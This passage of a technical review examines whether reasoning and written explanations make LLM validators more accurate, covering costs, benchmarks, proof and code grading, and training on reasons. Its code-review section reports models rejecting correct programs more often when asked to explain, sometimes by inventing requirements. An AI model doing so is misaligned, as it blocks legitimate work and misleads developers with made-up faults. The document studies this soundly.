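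The rubric also helped only if the model could use it. With the rubric, accuracy on safety rose from 71.6% to 84.5% for the 1.7B model but fell from 47.8% to 44.0% for the smallest model. The paper nevertheless describes the benefit as consistent across sizes. It reports no results for reasoning and a rubric together, a combination many developers would want to use.

### What reasoning costs

Jayarao and colleagues put the cost of reasoning for the 4B model at 1.82 times the computation of the same model without it. They calculated this from a formula. For a model with N layers, width d and expansion ratio r (how much wider its intermediate layers are), reading L input tokens takes

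N × [(4 + 2r)Ld² + 2dL²]

operations, and writing T output tokens takes

N × [(4 + 2r)Td² + 2d(LT + T(T − 1)/2)].

For texts of moderate length, the first term in each formula is the largest, so reading a token takes about as much compute as writing one. A validator's input is long because it contains the question and both answers. If the validator reads 1,000 tokens and writes 200 without reasoning or 1,000 with it, reasoning makes the output five times as long but raises the total only from 1,200 to 2,000 tokens, a factor of 1.67.

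In the paper's breakdown, the 4B model's output computation rose 3.6-fold on safety and 7.3-fold on mathematics and code. The total of 1.82 understates what many developers would pay, since companies that host models usually charge several times more for an output token than for an input token. It also understates the wait, because hardware can process input tokens in parallel but the model has to write its output one token at a time.

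The same breakdown suggests that, with reasoning off, the models still wrote more than a verdict. The 4B model's output took 18% to 30% as much computation as its input, far too much for a single letter. The experiment therefore probably compared long reasoning with a short explanation, so the 10.5-point gain would be in addition to whatever the short explanation contributed.

Even so, reasoning improved results more for the computation it used than the alternatives in the paper did. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt added 4.5 points but took 8.16 times the computation, because the examples made the input much longer. Aggregating several verdicts from the model without reasoning took three times the computation and added only 0.9 points, so reasoning evidently corrected many mistakes that aggregation could not.

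### Mathematics and code compared with safety and knowledge

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, repeated the comparison with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. They prompted the models for a short explanation before the verdict when reasoning was off, and for an explanation of any length when it was on. As a fourth pair, they compared Llama-3.1-8B with a separate Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. The table gives overall figures from their appendix.

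| Validator | Accuracy, reasoning off | Accuracy, reasoning on | Cost in tokens, relative to reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.0% | 78.4% | 19.1 times |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.0% | 86.5% | 6.3 times |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.2% | 87.9% | 6.4 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its reasoning version | 67.3% | 79.9% | 4.1 times |

The Qwen3 token ratios come from a test in which the models used reasoning on more than 99% of items. They look much higher than 1.82 mainly because Zhang and colleagues counted only generated tokens and left out the input. A sixfold increase for the 4B model fits the three- to sevenfold increase in output that Jayarao and colleagues calculated. The ratio also varied with the material. For Qwen3-4B, reasoning multiplied the tokens by 3.4 on a set of safety comparisons and by 11.2 on Magpie Ultra, a large set of comparisons used to train models.

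On all three benchmarks, reasoning improved accuracy most per token in mathematics and coding. It helped little on safety and knowledge questions, and in some cases it lowered accuracy. Half of JudgeBench is college-level knowledge questions from fields such as law and chemistry, so a validator's average gain on that benchmark depends heavily on questions where reasoning helps little.

In one of the paper's examples, the validator compared two answers to the question of how many times 7 divides the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 50. The correct answer is 8, because there are seven multiples of 7 in that range and 49 counts twice, being 7 × 7. Without reasoning, the validator chose the answer with the more detailed explanation, which had the wrong count for 49. With reasoning, it worked out the count itself and chose correctly.

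In another example, about testing a patient's sense of vibration with a tuning fork, reasoning led the validator to the wrong verdict. Without reasoning, it chose the right answer, partly because that answer was more detailed. With reasoning, it considered the fork's frequency and which arm to test, then concluded that a different option was correct. Zhang and colleagues attribute the error to irrelevant considerations. A simpler explanation is that the model lacked the medical fact, which reasoning could not supply.

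These results led Zhang and colleagues to build a router, a small neural network that decides for each item whether the validator should reason. Its input is a numerical summary of the question and the two answers. It is trained to maximize correct verdicts while keeping average compute within a set limit. Training gives extra weight to items where the router does badly, in case future items look more like those. With the Llama pair, the router reached 80.4% accuracy at 2.45 times the baseline compute, slightly better than the 79.9% from reasoning on every item at 4.12 times. A random mix of the two modes reached 75.0% at 2.88 times. The router can beat constant reasoning because reasoning turns some right verdicts into wrong ones. Asking the validator whether it needed to reason was useless, because the Qwen3 models answered yes on at least 99.5% of items.

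### Less or more reasoning in recent models

Many developers now choose between levels of reasoning effort rather than between reasoning and none. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, October 2026) compared low and medium effort in ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. The models, acting as validators, checked answers that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had given to 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. They saw each question, Gemini's answer and the correct answer, and judged whether Gemini's answer was correct.

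Each model used three prompts at both effort levels, which makes 60 set-ups. The researchers sorted the items by how far these set-ups agreed.

| Items | Number | Verdicts that changed with effort | Accuracy, medium effort | Accuracy, low effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All set-ups agreed | 429 | 0% | 100% by definition | 100% by definition |
| At least 90% agreed | 124 | 4.8% | 96.8% | 96.1% |
| Fewer than 90% agreed | 47 | 13.5% | 64.2% | 64.5% |
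| All items | 600 | 2.0% | 96.5% | 96.4% |

Changing the reasoning effort changed average accuracy by only 0.1 points, or 21 extra errors in 18,000 verdicts. In a typical comparison, about 12 of the 600 verdicts (2.0%) changed, and about half of these were on the 47 ambiguous items. The choice of prompt or model mattered more. On the ambiguous items, changing the prompt altered 17.5% of verdicts, and changing the model altered 36.5%.

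Some differences between models don't show in the averages. At low effort, GPT-5.6 Terra was 1.0 point less accurate than at medium effort, while DeepSeek V4 Pro was 0.6 points more accurate. Qwen 3.8 27B was almost equally accurate at both levels, but its mix of errors changed. At medium effort, 38 of its 49 errors were wrong answers that it passed. At low effort, it passed 28 wrong answers and failed 28 right ones. This change could matter to a developer who uses the verdicts as rewards in training.

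The study's design limits what it can show about reasoning in general. Every validator had the correct answer in front of it, so it mostly had to decide whether two answers meant the same thing. Yamauchi and colleagues likewise found that written reasons added almost nothing when GPT-4o had both criteria and a reference answer. Both settings in the study also involved reasoning, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a developer switched reasoning off.

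The labels are another weakness. Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority verdict as the truth where at least 90% of the set-ups agreed, and labelled only the other 47 items by hand. If medium effort had enabled a few validators to spot an error that most missed, their correct verdicts would have been scored as wrong. This affects the accuracy figures but not the 2.0%, which doesn't depend on labels.

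The effect of effort on individual verdicts may be smaller than 2.0%, because two runs at the same effort level would probably disagree on some items too. The study doesn't measure that disagreement, since it compares different set-ups instead of repeated runs of one.

### Translations and summaries

*DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini* (Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with similar non-reasoning models at rating translations and summaries, which usually have no single correct score. For translations, both kinds of model listed the errors and rated how serious each was. For summaries, they scored coherence, factual consistency, relevance and fluency. The table shows correlations with human ratings, with the reasoning model's figure first.

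| Reasoning model / ordinary model | Summaries, average of four qualities | Summaries, factual consistency | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 / DeepSeek-V3 | 0.351 / 0.399 | 0.565 / 0.331 | 0.364 / 0.490 | 0.441 / 0.512 |
| R1 Llama 70B / Llama 3.3 70B | 0.315 / 0.375 | 0.228 / 0.293 | 0.421 / 0.590 | 0.451 / 0.522 |
| R1 Qwen 32B / Qwen2.5 32B | 0.355 / 0.393 | 0.540 / 0.449 | 0.388 / 0.521 | 0.465 / 0.519 |
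| R1 Llama 8B / Llama 3.1 8B | 0.174 / 0.228 | 0.251 / 0.312 | 0.310 / 0.476 | 0.410 / 0.421 |
| o3-mini, high effort / GPT-4o mini | 0.337 / 0.346 | 0.242 / 0.430 | 0.577 / 0.410 | 0.568 / 0.487 |

On summaries, the ordinary model had the higher average in all five pairs. Only two of the five reasoning models did better on factual consistency, and OpenAI's o3-mini did much worse than GPT-4o mini. Larionov and colleagues nonetheless emphasise factual consistency as a strength of reasoning models. Reasoning could plausibly help there, since a validator can check each claim against the article.

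When judging translations, the four reasoning models based on DeepSeek-R1 did worse than their ordinary counterparts in both of these language pairs, while o3-mini did better. In one example, R1 found two minor problems with wording and structure but rated them as more serious than they were. A model that checks a translation phrase by phrase will find many small faults, so it can score the translation too low even if every fault is real.

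The models in each pair differ in more than reasoning. DeepSeek gave R1 extra training that may have weakened other skills, and pairing GPT-4o mini with o3-mini is a guess, because OpenAI hasn't published the size of either model. The three effort levels of o3-mini are a cleaner comparison. From low to high effort, o3-mini's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.471 to 0.577 for English to German and from 0.491 to 0.568 for Chinese to English. It barely changed for Hebrew to English (0.413 to 0.421) or, on average, for summaries (0.335 to 0.337).

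Within a single setting, longer reasoning only weakly predicted a more accurate score. When o3-mini scored translations at high effort, the length of its reasoning correlated at −0.118 with the size of its error and at −0.474 with the score it gave. It tended to write more about translations it scored low, whether or not the human raters agreed. For R1 on translations, length was almost unrelated to error, at −0.015. A long chain of reasoning is therefore poor evidence that a verdict is right.

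### Questions without an agreed answer

Moral and legal questions often have no trusted answer, so researchers can measure stability but not accuracy. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* compared five models with and without reasoning. Agreement between the models was almost the same in both modes (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 and 0.79). On 21 scenarios where the models disagreed strongly, alpha rose from 0.08 to 0.23 with reasoning, but the study made so many comparisons that this could be chance.

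With reasoning, three of the five models gave more stable verdicts. They were less likely to change their verdict when the people in a scenario belonged to a different demographic group, and neither of the other two became more likely to. As with the order of answers, reasoning seems to help some models ignore details that shouldn't matter.

A validator may, however, have good reason to change its verdict when the arguments it reads change. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had models decide 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, all of which had divided the human judges. Other models of varying persuasiveness wrote the arguments for each side, and Suttle and Lillis measured how much the decision depended on which models had argued the case. They point out that a good judge must be open to persuasion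 but shouldn't simply side with the better advocate.

Suttle and Lillis cite earlier work that found reasoning models are harder to persuade. When a question has a known answer, researchers can check whether this resistance preserves correct answers or wrong ones. They can't check this in a split appeal case, so a lower rate of changed verdicts isn't necessarily an improvement.

### Why the studies differ

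The kind of task explains much of the difference between these results. Two of the studies used the same pair of models, Llama-3.1-8B and a version of it trained on R1's outputs. The reasoning version was 12.6 points more accurate in Zhang and colleagues' comparisons but worse at scoring summaries and translations in Larionov and colleagues' study. Model size and training therefore can't explain the reversal.

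The form of the verdict may also have contributed. Zhang and colleagues' validators chose between two answers, while Larionov and colleagues' validators scored one text at a time. Wang, Zhang and Choi found a similar split with ordinary written reasons, which mostly helped small models pick the better of two replies but made them less accurate when they scored each reply separately. No study here varied the task and the form of the verdict independently, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

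Model size matters mainly because it affects how hard the items are for the model. Reasoning helped most when the items were moderately hard. It did little when the model already judged almost everything correctly, as the 4B Qwen3 model did on ordinary chat, or when the items were too hard for it, as hard chat was for the 0.6B model. A gain measured on a small model in 2025 therefore doesn't predict a much stronger model's gain on the same items, although the stronger model may gain as much on harder ones.

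The gain from reasoning also depends on what the validator already has. In Jayarao and colleagues' experiment, a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the 4B model's accuracy without reasoning from 77.1% to 85.7% on mathematics and code. That is nearly half of the 19 points that reasoning added, and it took about 1.5 times the computation, not counting the computation used to write the reference. Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave every validator a correct reference answer and at least some reasoning, which left little room for extra reasoning effort to improve the verdicts.

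## Written checks of mathematics and code

Reasoning modes improved verdicts most in mathematics and code, where the case for written reasons is also strongest. One wrong step can invalidate a solution that reads well, and the validator often has to redo that step to find the error. Written checks have helped models choose correct answers to mathematics problems, but they have required a lot of computation. Few studies of proof grading include direct verdicts for comparison. With code, asking for an explanation has mostly made validators reject more correct programs.

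### A flawed solution, judged directly and step by step

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Tim, who cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to streaming services instead. Netflix costs $10 a month. Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost $10 each, but Tim gets 20% off for taking both. In a model's solution, the bundle costs $10 × 80% = $8, the total with Netflix is $18, and Tim saves $42.

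All of the arithmetic is correct, but the solution doesn't account for the word "each", so it charges Tim for one service instead of two. A validator that gives a direct verdict has to detect this error as it reads. The researchers trained a classifier that outputs only a number, and it scored this solution 0.999 out of 1.

A validator that checks step by step writes down what each step should have been. When it reaches the bundle, it notes that two services at $10 come to $20, takes off 20% to get $16, and marks the step as incorrect. (The correct result is that Tim pays $26 and saves $34.) It can then use this written error to judge whether the answer is correct. The average score from 32 such checks was 0.0015.

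Checks can also contain mistakes. In another problem, Carol spends four hours writing a song, two hours recording it and 90 minutes editing it, and the question is what percentage of her time she spent editing. The solution divides 90 minutes by 7.5 hours and gets 12%, when the right answer is 1.5 / 7.5 = 20%. The validator catches this error in its check, but also marks the previous step as incorrect, although that step correctly added the times to get 7.5 hours.

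### Averaging over several checks

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues trained validators for best-of-N selection in two forms. The direct form answers "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a solution is correct, and its score is the probability of "Yes", p(Yes | x), where x is the problem with its solution. The other form writes a check r first, so its score is p(Yes | x, r).

Different checks of the same solution can lead to different scores, so the researchers generate K checks and average:

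score = (1/K) × Σ p(Yes | x, rᵢ).

They call this majority voting, although it averages probabilities instead of counting votes. As K grows, the average approaches the overall probability of "Yes".

In one of their examples, a solution to a problem from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, contained a mistake in simplifying an equation. The average score across 32 checks was 0.438, while the classifier gave the solution 0.827. If each check ended in near-certainty, as verdicts after written reasons often do, about 14 of the 32 missed the error, and two single checks would disagree about half the time. The average can still be useful, because best-of-N only requires correct solutions to score higher than wrong ones.

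The researchers trained small Gemma models on grade-school math problems and had them choose among solutions by Gemini 1.0 Pro. On GSM8K, a set of such problems, choosing by written checks raised the share solved from 73% to 93.4%. But the 73% is for Gemini without any validator, so the increase doesn't show how much the written checks themselves added. Results on harder mathematics questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, are a better measure of their effect.

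| Questions | No validator | Classifier | Written checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

The direct form did about as well as the classifier or slightly better, so the classifier's results roughly indicate how well direct verdicts would have done. Compared with those results, written checks added 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points on these questions, and more on the harder ones. The benefit seems to have been larger on two word puzzles, one of which was to join the last letters of a list of words. The validator for these puzzles was trained on flawless checks written by a program, and it chose almost as well as a perfect validator would have.

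Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues report that written checks were substantially better than direct verdicts, but their comparison favours the checks. The two kinds of verifier were trained on different data, and each solution got 32 written checks but only one direct verdict. Averaging helps by itself. On GSM8K, averaging two checks led to better choices than using one check written at temperature zero. But averaging doesn't explain the whole advantage, because even a single written check could beat the classifier on college mathematics.

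On MATH, the validator that wrote checks also needed only about five candidate solutions to do as well as the classifier did with 32. This count leaves out the compute used to write the checks.

### Whether to check a solution or write another one

A developer can also choose an answer without a validator, by having the model solve the problem many times and taking the most common answer. This is called self-consistency. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared it with written checks at equal cost. If one solution costs 1 unit of computation and one check costs λ units, then S solutions with V checks each cost

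C = S × (1 + λV).

In the main experiment, a check could be twice as long as a solution, so λ was 2. One solution with 32 checks therefore takes as much compute as 65 solutions with no checks, and four solutions with 32 checks each take as much as 260.

With the checks, Llama-3.1-8B needed a quarter as many solutions to match self-consistency but eight times as much total computation. The table compares the two methods for several models, with the computation for self-consistency as the baseline.

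| Model and problems | Computation to match self-consistency | Gain over self-consistency | Computation for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8 times | 3.8% | 128 times |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | 64 times | 5.4% | 512 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4 times | 1.7% | 64 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B, GPQA (science) | Not given | 2.5% | 256 times |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 (competition) | 4 times | 2.5% | 16 times |
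| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 (competition) | 16 times | Almost doubled | 256 times |

The two small models were trained specifically to write checks, while the other two were only prompted to do so. Most of the gains are small for tests of this size. With 128 problems from MATH and 64 from GPQA, the gains on those sets amount to two to seven problems.

The checks helped most on hard problems. On the hardest level of MATH, they raised the share of problems solved by up to 30% relative to self-consistency. Self-consistency picks the most common answer, which is wrong more often on hard problems. A good validator can pick out a correct answer even if it appears only once.

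Singhi and colleagues also worked out how to divide an amount of computation, C, between writing solutions and checking them. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39. With 100 times the computation, the model should write about 14 times as many solutions and check each one about 6 times as often. Both numbers matter because the validator can't pick a correct solution if the model hasn't written one, and it may pick a wrong one if it makes too few checks.

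The study didn't test direct verdicts. A direct verdict takes only one token to write, so by the formula it uses almost no compute, although the model still has to read the solution. At some compute budgets, a direct validator choosing among many solutions might do better than either method tested. Self-consistency requires short answers that a program can compare. Two correct proofs may have no sentence in common, so a developer choosing between proofs still needs a validator.

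### Competition proofs

*Rethinking LLM Judges*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, provides the most relevant comparison for proofs. It tested five models on two sets of human-graded competition mathematics, Putnam-AXIOM-Grading and IMO-GradingBench. When the models reasoned freely before scoring, their scores often became less consistent, and their agreement with the human grades did not change significantly. When the prompt structured their reasoning, agreement recovered and was often better than without reasoning. The benefit of structure was clearest for reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1.

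A fixed structure probably reduces the variation between chains, as the shared rubrics seem to have done in SAGE.

The paper's most reliable method was a single prompt in which the model compared the student's solution with a reference answer. It was among the three best methods for all five models and the best for three of them. More elaborate methods, including G-Eval and debates between copies of a model, consistently did worse than simpler ones.

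*Mixture of Graders*, published later in 2026, tested 13 grading methods on the same two sets and found that comparison with a reference was best only on average. For 76% of problems, another method did better than the best single default. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because if 13 methods were equally good and differed only by chance, any one of them would fail to come first on about 92% of problems.

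Better evidence comes from a small model trained to choose a grading method using only the problem and the reference answer. It reduced the squared error of the grades by up to 27.8% compared with the best single method. It also worked on solutions from a model whose solutions it had not been trained on. The best method therefore seems to depend on the problem, which may be why studies that use a single prompt to ask for reasons have conflicting results.

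A reference solution doesn't always help a grader. In *QED-Nano* (2026), a project to train a small model to write proofs, adding one slightly reduced the grader's agreement with the "correct" grades in the project's own test set. Those grades came from Gemini 3 Pro, so lower agreement doesn't necessarily mean the grader was less accurate.

### Proof studies without direct verdicts

Other recent studies of mathematical grading compare different ways of grading with reasons, so they can't show what the reasons add. They do show how large a gap remains between validators that reason and human graders.

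In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 US Mathematical Olympiad. They designed each error to lower the grade by a specific number of points out of seven. They then had 20 models grade the resulting 48 solutions, using the reasoning versions by default. Two human experts gave the same grade to 58% of the solutions and grades within one point of each other to 85%. Their quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa that counts large gaps more heavily, was 0.76, higher than any model's.

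The researchers' own method, MABGrader, uses reasons in an unusual way. The model first writes a justification for each possible grade from 0 to 7. It then rates how fair one of the justified grades is, and repeats this for 16 rounds. In each round, after every grade has had one rating, a program picks the grade with the highest value of

m + c × √(2 ln t / n),

where m is the grade's average rating so far, n is how many ratings it has had, t is the number of the round, and c controls how much the program explores. Grades with high ratings get more attention, but grades with few ratings also get another chance.

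MABGrader's weighted kappa was 26.4% higher than that of ProofGrader, an earlier system described by Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*. MABGrader also did better than a majority vote over 16 separate gradings. The model has to argue for every grade, so a persuasive argument for one grade is no longer evidence that it is correct, and the model has to compare the arguments. However, the test set is small, and the benefit may come more from the comparison than from the written reasons.

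*RefGrader* (2025) tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could grade proofs in one step, and reports that the model reliably flagged incorrect proofs but struggled to award the right partial credit. To address this, the paper proposes finding the reference solution most similar to the student's, breaking it into main steps, and deriving a rubric from those steps before grading.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes how MathArena, a public evaluation platform for mathematics, used a jury of three models with rubrics to grade the 2026 US olympiad. If the three scores were within a point of each other, the lowest counted. A person then reviewed the grading alongside the models' explanations. This saves experts time, but the explanations may also sway them, as GPT-4's judgements swayed some human raters in the MT-Bench study.

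Dekoninck and colleagues now avoid proof grading where they can. For questions with a short final answer, the validator only has to decide whether the answer matches the reference, and its verdicts agree with the true labels on 99.65% of responses. In another test, they ask models to prove a false statement. The validator doesn't have to follow the mathematics, because any response that claims a proof must be wrong.

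*RealMath-Eval* had four models analyse high-school students' solutions against a rubric before scoring them. No model exactly matched the expert's score on more than 38% of solutions, while two human graders agreed on 82% of a smaller sample. Gemini 3 Pro matched the expert on 68% of solutions written by other models, but on only 38% of those written by students. A validator that does well on model-written work may therefore be much less accurate on students' work.

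In 64 cases, Gemini's score for a student was at least two points off. The most common cause, in 26 of them, was misjudging how severely to penalize an error. The model often gave partial credit after a calculation mistake where the human graders, following the rubric, gave none. Working through every step doesn't prevent this kind of error, because the validator can still apply the wrong standard when it assigns the score.

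### Choosing between two programs

Code also contains steps that a validator has to work out. In one example, Claude Haiku 5.5 reviewed a faulty function for finding the greatest common divisor. It traced the call for 35 and 21 and found that the function then called itself with 14 and 21 repeatedly, so it would never finish. A validator that doesn't trace the calls could easily miss this, because the code looks almost the same as a correct version.

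*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on 5,352 pairs of responses to programming problems, with one correct response in each pair. The general models first wrote their own solution and then compared the two responses with it, so the study has no results for the same models giving a verdict directly. Reasoning models judged 63% to 82% of pairs correctly on average, compared with 53% to 59% for the other models that wrote an analysis.

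Two of the models, both called AceCodeRM, output only a score and were right on 53% and 55% of pairs. The ordinary models' written analyses therefore seem to have added little on these difficult pairs. This comparison is rough because the models also differ in age, size and training.

Swapping the order of the two responses changed accuracy by up to 14 points for some models. Scoring each response separately avoids this problem but produces many ties. With scores from 1 to 5, Qwen3-14B scored the correct program higher on 45.5% of pairs, lower on 7.6%, and the same on 46.9%. If half of the ties count as correct, its accuracy is 69%, close to the 72% it reached when choosing between the programs directly. Averaging scores over several runs might break many of the ties, but Jiang and colleagues don't report trying this.

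### Explanations and the rejection of correct code

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models short Python programs, each in a correct and a buggy version, and asked whether the program met a written requirement. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and a third also asked the model to fix any program it rejected.

GPT-4o became much stricter with more detailed prompts. On MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, it rejected 35.9% of correct programs when it gave only a verdict, 74.1% when it also explained, and 87.9% when it also had to propose a fix. Its wrong acceptances fell from 3.7% to almost zero. Mistral Small, by contrast, rejected fewer correct programs when asked for an explanation (47.8% instead of 60.9%) but accepted more buggy ones.

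The models wrote their verdict before the explanation, so only the request for an explanation can have caused these changes. The third prompt asks for a justification and a fix only if the answer is no, which may suggest to the model that there is a fault. Jin and Chen also classified the reasons for 4,190 wrong rejections. In 48% of them, the model claimed a flaw in the program's logic, and in 14% it invented a requirement.

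In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) repeated the study with six newer models and found serious errors in the original labels. The code meant to check the MBPP programs never ran the tests, so any program that loaded would pass. Some programs labelled correct were defective, and the models were right to reject them. The table shows how often the validators rejected programs labelled correct.

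| Validators and labels | Verdict only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's six models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's six models, labels checked with stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's six models, labels also checked against the requirements | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The newer models rejected far fewer correct programs, but the longer prompt still made them stricter. With the labels in the third row, which also cover Java versions of some programs, the models rejected 14.0% of correct programs when asked for an explanation without a fix, so most of the increase came from the request for an explanation. Wrong acceptances hardly changed, at 1.0% for a verdict alone and 0.8% with an explanation and fix.

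Better labels reduced the apparent harm from 5.4 percentage points to 2.2, because many of the extra programs that the models rejected under the longer prompt had real defects. The figure is 3.7 points if programs that fail only at extreme numbers count as correct. Farrag also looked for hidden defects mainly in programs that the validators had rejected, which makes the validators look better than a search of all the programs would.

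Of 2,537 pairs of verdicts on programs labelled correct, 158 changed from yes to no under the longer prompt and 22 from no to yes. Farrag collected one answer per prompt, so some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, and the study can't show whether explanations made the verdicts more or less stable. Claude Haiku 5.5 ran at high reasoning effort, and the other five models mostly used their default reasoning settings. Some models may therefore have reasoned at length before giving either verdict, and with the longer prompt that reasoning would have come after the request for an explanation.

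The explanations came after the verdict but were still useful to a developer. When a model correctly rejected a program with a planted bug, its explanation identified that bug in 99.5% of cases, according to other models that Farrag used as judges. Farrag estimates that in a batch of 100 programs, 10 of them buggy, the longer prompt would cause about two more wrong rejections than a prompt that asks only for a verdict.

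## Experiments that train validators on reasons

Most of the experiments so far used models without further training. A developer who has collected human verdicts can also train a validator on them, with or without reasons. In most comparisons, validators trained to write reasons were more accurate than those trained on verdicts alone, though the gain ranged from almost nothing to about six percentage points. The gain depended heavily on who had written the reasons. Researchers rarely measured stability.

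### Training on labels, reasons or rewards

The simplest method uses only labels, the trusted verdicts in the training data. Many developers build a reward model this way. They replace the layer that picks the next token with one that outputs a score, r. For a question x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, training lowers

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the gap between the scores into a probability. With scores of 2 and 1, the model gives the preferred answer a 73% chance of being better. It writes no reasons.

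A developer can instead train the model to write a reason t and then the label y. Training then lowers

−log π(t | x) − log π(y | x, t),

where π is the probability the model gives to a text. A reason may have hundreds of tokens and a label only one, so most of the training goes into imitating the reason. People write reasons slowly and at great expense, so developers usually take them from a stronger model or from the validator itself.

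In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own reasons and a verdict, and earns a reward if the verdict matches the label. The developer doesn't prescribe what the reasons contain. In *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model judges each pair several times, and a program compares each attempt's reward with the average. If three of four attempts are right and earn 1 point each, the average is 0.75. Each right attempt is then 0.25 above average and the wrong one 0.75 below, so training makes the right attempts more probable and the wrong one less probable. Li and colleagues point out that with only two possible verdicts, a validator often reaches the right one by luck, and training then reinforces whatever reasons it wrote beforehand.

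### Reasons inferred from human ratings

Most collections of human ratings don't include the raters' reasons, so *Through the Judge's Eyes* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tried to reconstruct them. For each item, a reasoning model read the rating guidelines and the item, then wrote out its reasoning and a rating 16 times. The researchers kept the first reasoning that ended in the same rating the human gave. They did this once with DeepSeek-R1 and once with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

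They used eight rating tasks from five datasets, covering short stories, student essays, news summaries, Chinese-to-English translations and chatbot replies. For items rated by several people, they removed those with widely differing ratings and used the median rating for each of the rest. This left 6,934 of 19,950 translations, so the translation results apply only to texts on which people largely agreed.

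The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, based on Qwen3, to write the reasoning and then the rating. The table shows how well its ratings agreed with human ratings, measured by Kendall's tau. Ignoring ties, tau is the share of pairs of items that two raters put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Task | Before training | Trained on ratings only | Trained on reasons and ratings |
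|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, complexity | 0.177 | 0.329 | 0.463 |
| Stories, engagement | 0.275 | 0.166 | 0.048 |
| Student essays | 0.202 | 0.283 | 0.322 |
| Summaries, consistency | 0.141 | 0.193 | 0.276 |
| Summaries, fluency | 0.275 | 0.167 | 0.319 |
| Translations | 0.171 | 0.217 | 0.260 |
| Chatbot replies, correctness | 0.162 | 0.103 | 0.297 |
| Chatbot replies, helpfulness | 0.176 | 0.072 | 0.264 |
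| Average | 0.197 | 0.191 | 0.281 |

The last column uses DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Training on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning worked about as well, with an average of 0.280. Explanations from GPT-4o, which has no reasoning mode, gave 0.237. A second model, based on Llama, improved from 0.151 to 0.216. Training on reasons failed for rating how engaging stories are, and the model's ratings ended up almost unrelated to people's. Zhang, Gao and colleagues suspect that this task had too few good examples.

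Training on ratings alone made the model slightly worse on average. More than half of the difference between the two trained versions comes from the two chatbot tasks, where training on ratings alone made the model worse and training on reasons made it better.

The two versions in this comparison differed in more than whether they were trained on reasons. The researchers trained the reasons version on one task at a time, but they describe the ratings-only version as using "all available training data across all tasks". The ratings-only version therefore seems to have been trained on more items, including those for which no reasoning matched the human rating, and it may have had to learn all eight tasks at once.

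The two versions also used different amounts of computation. The reasons version processed far more text in training and then reasoned before every rating. The ratings-only version answered directly, although the underlying model was designed to reason first. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the benefit came from learning from reasons and how much came from being allowed to reason. A fairer control would reward the model for correct ratings and let it reason first.

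The reasons also came from much larger models, so the small model may simply have learned from a better rater. The researchers filtered all the reasoning they used for training by the human rating. Training another version on unfiltered reasoning would have shown how much the human ratings contributed.

### Rewriting the rating guidelines

Companies often keep a model's weights private, so outsiders can't train it this way. For such models, Zhang, Gao and colleagues used the inferred reasons to improve the guidelines in the prompt. A language model turned ten pieces of reasoning for each rating level into step-by-step instructions. It also extracted short criticisms from 50 pieces per level and used the most typical ones to write a more detailed rubric.

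Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1 then rated items with the old and new guidelines. Their average tau with human ratings rose from 0.316 to 0.361 with guidelines based on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and to 0.341 with those based on gpt-oss-120b's. Even with the old guidelines, these models agreed with human ratings more than the small trained model did.

The four models also agreed more with one another. Their intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters are perfectly consistent, rose from 0.580 to 0.621 and 0.607. In one example, people gave a story a 2 for complexity. Claude gave it a 1 and DeepSeek a 3 with the old guidelines, and both gave it a 2 with the new ones.

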